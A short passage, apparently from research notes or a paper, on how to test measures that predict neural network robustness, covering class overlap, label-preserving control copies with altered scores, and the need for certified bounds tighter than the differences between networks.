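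The overlap between classes is the same for every network trained on the same data, so measuring it does not help rank them, but it could show how much of each network's risk is avoidable.

The test should also include copies of each network that output different scores but predict the same labels. The new scores can change the surrogate loss and the certified radius, but not the class stability or the boundary mass. If a score-based measure predicted well only among networks trained in the same way, and failed on these copies, its success would reflect the training method more than the decision boundary.

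For large networks, upper and lower bounds would have to replace exact distances. Suppose one network's accuracy under attack is between 50% and 60%, and another's is between 52% and 65%. Either could be more robust, so we couldn't tell whether a measure ranked them correctly. For a useful comparison, the gap between the bounds must be smaller than the difference between the networks.
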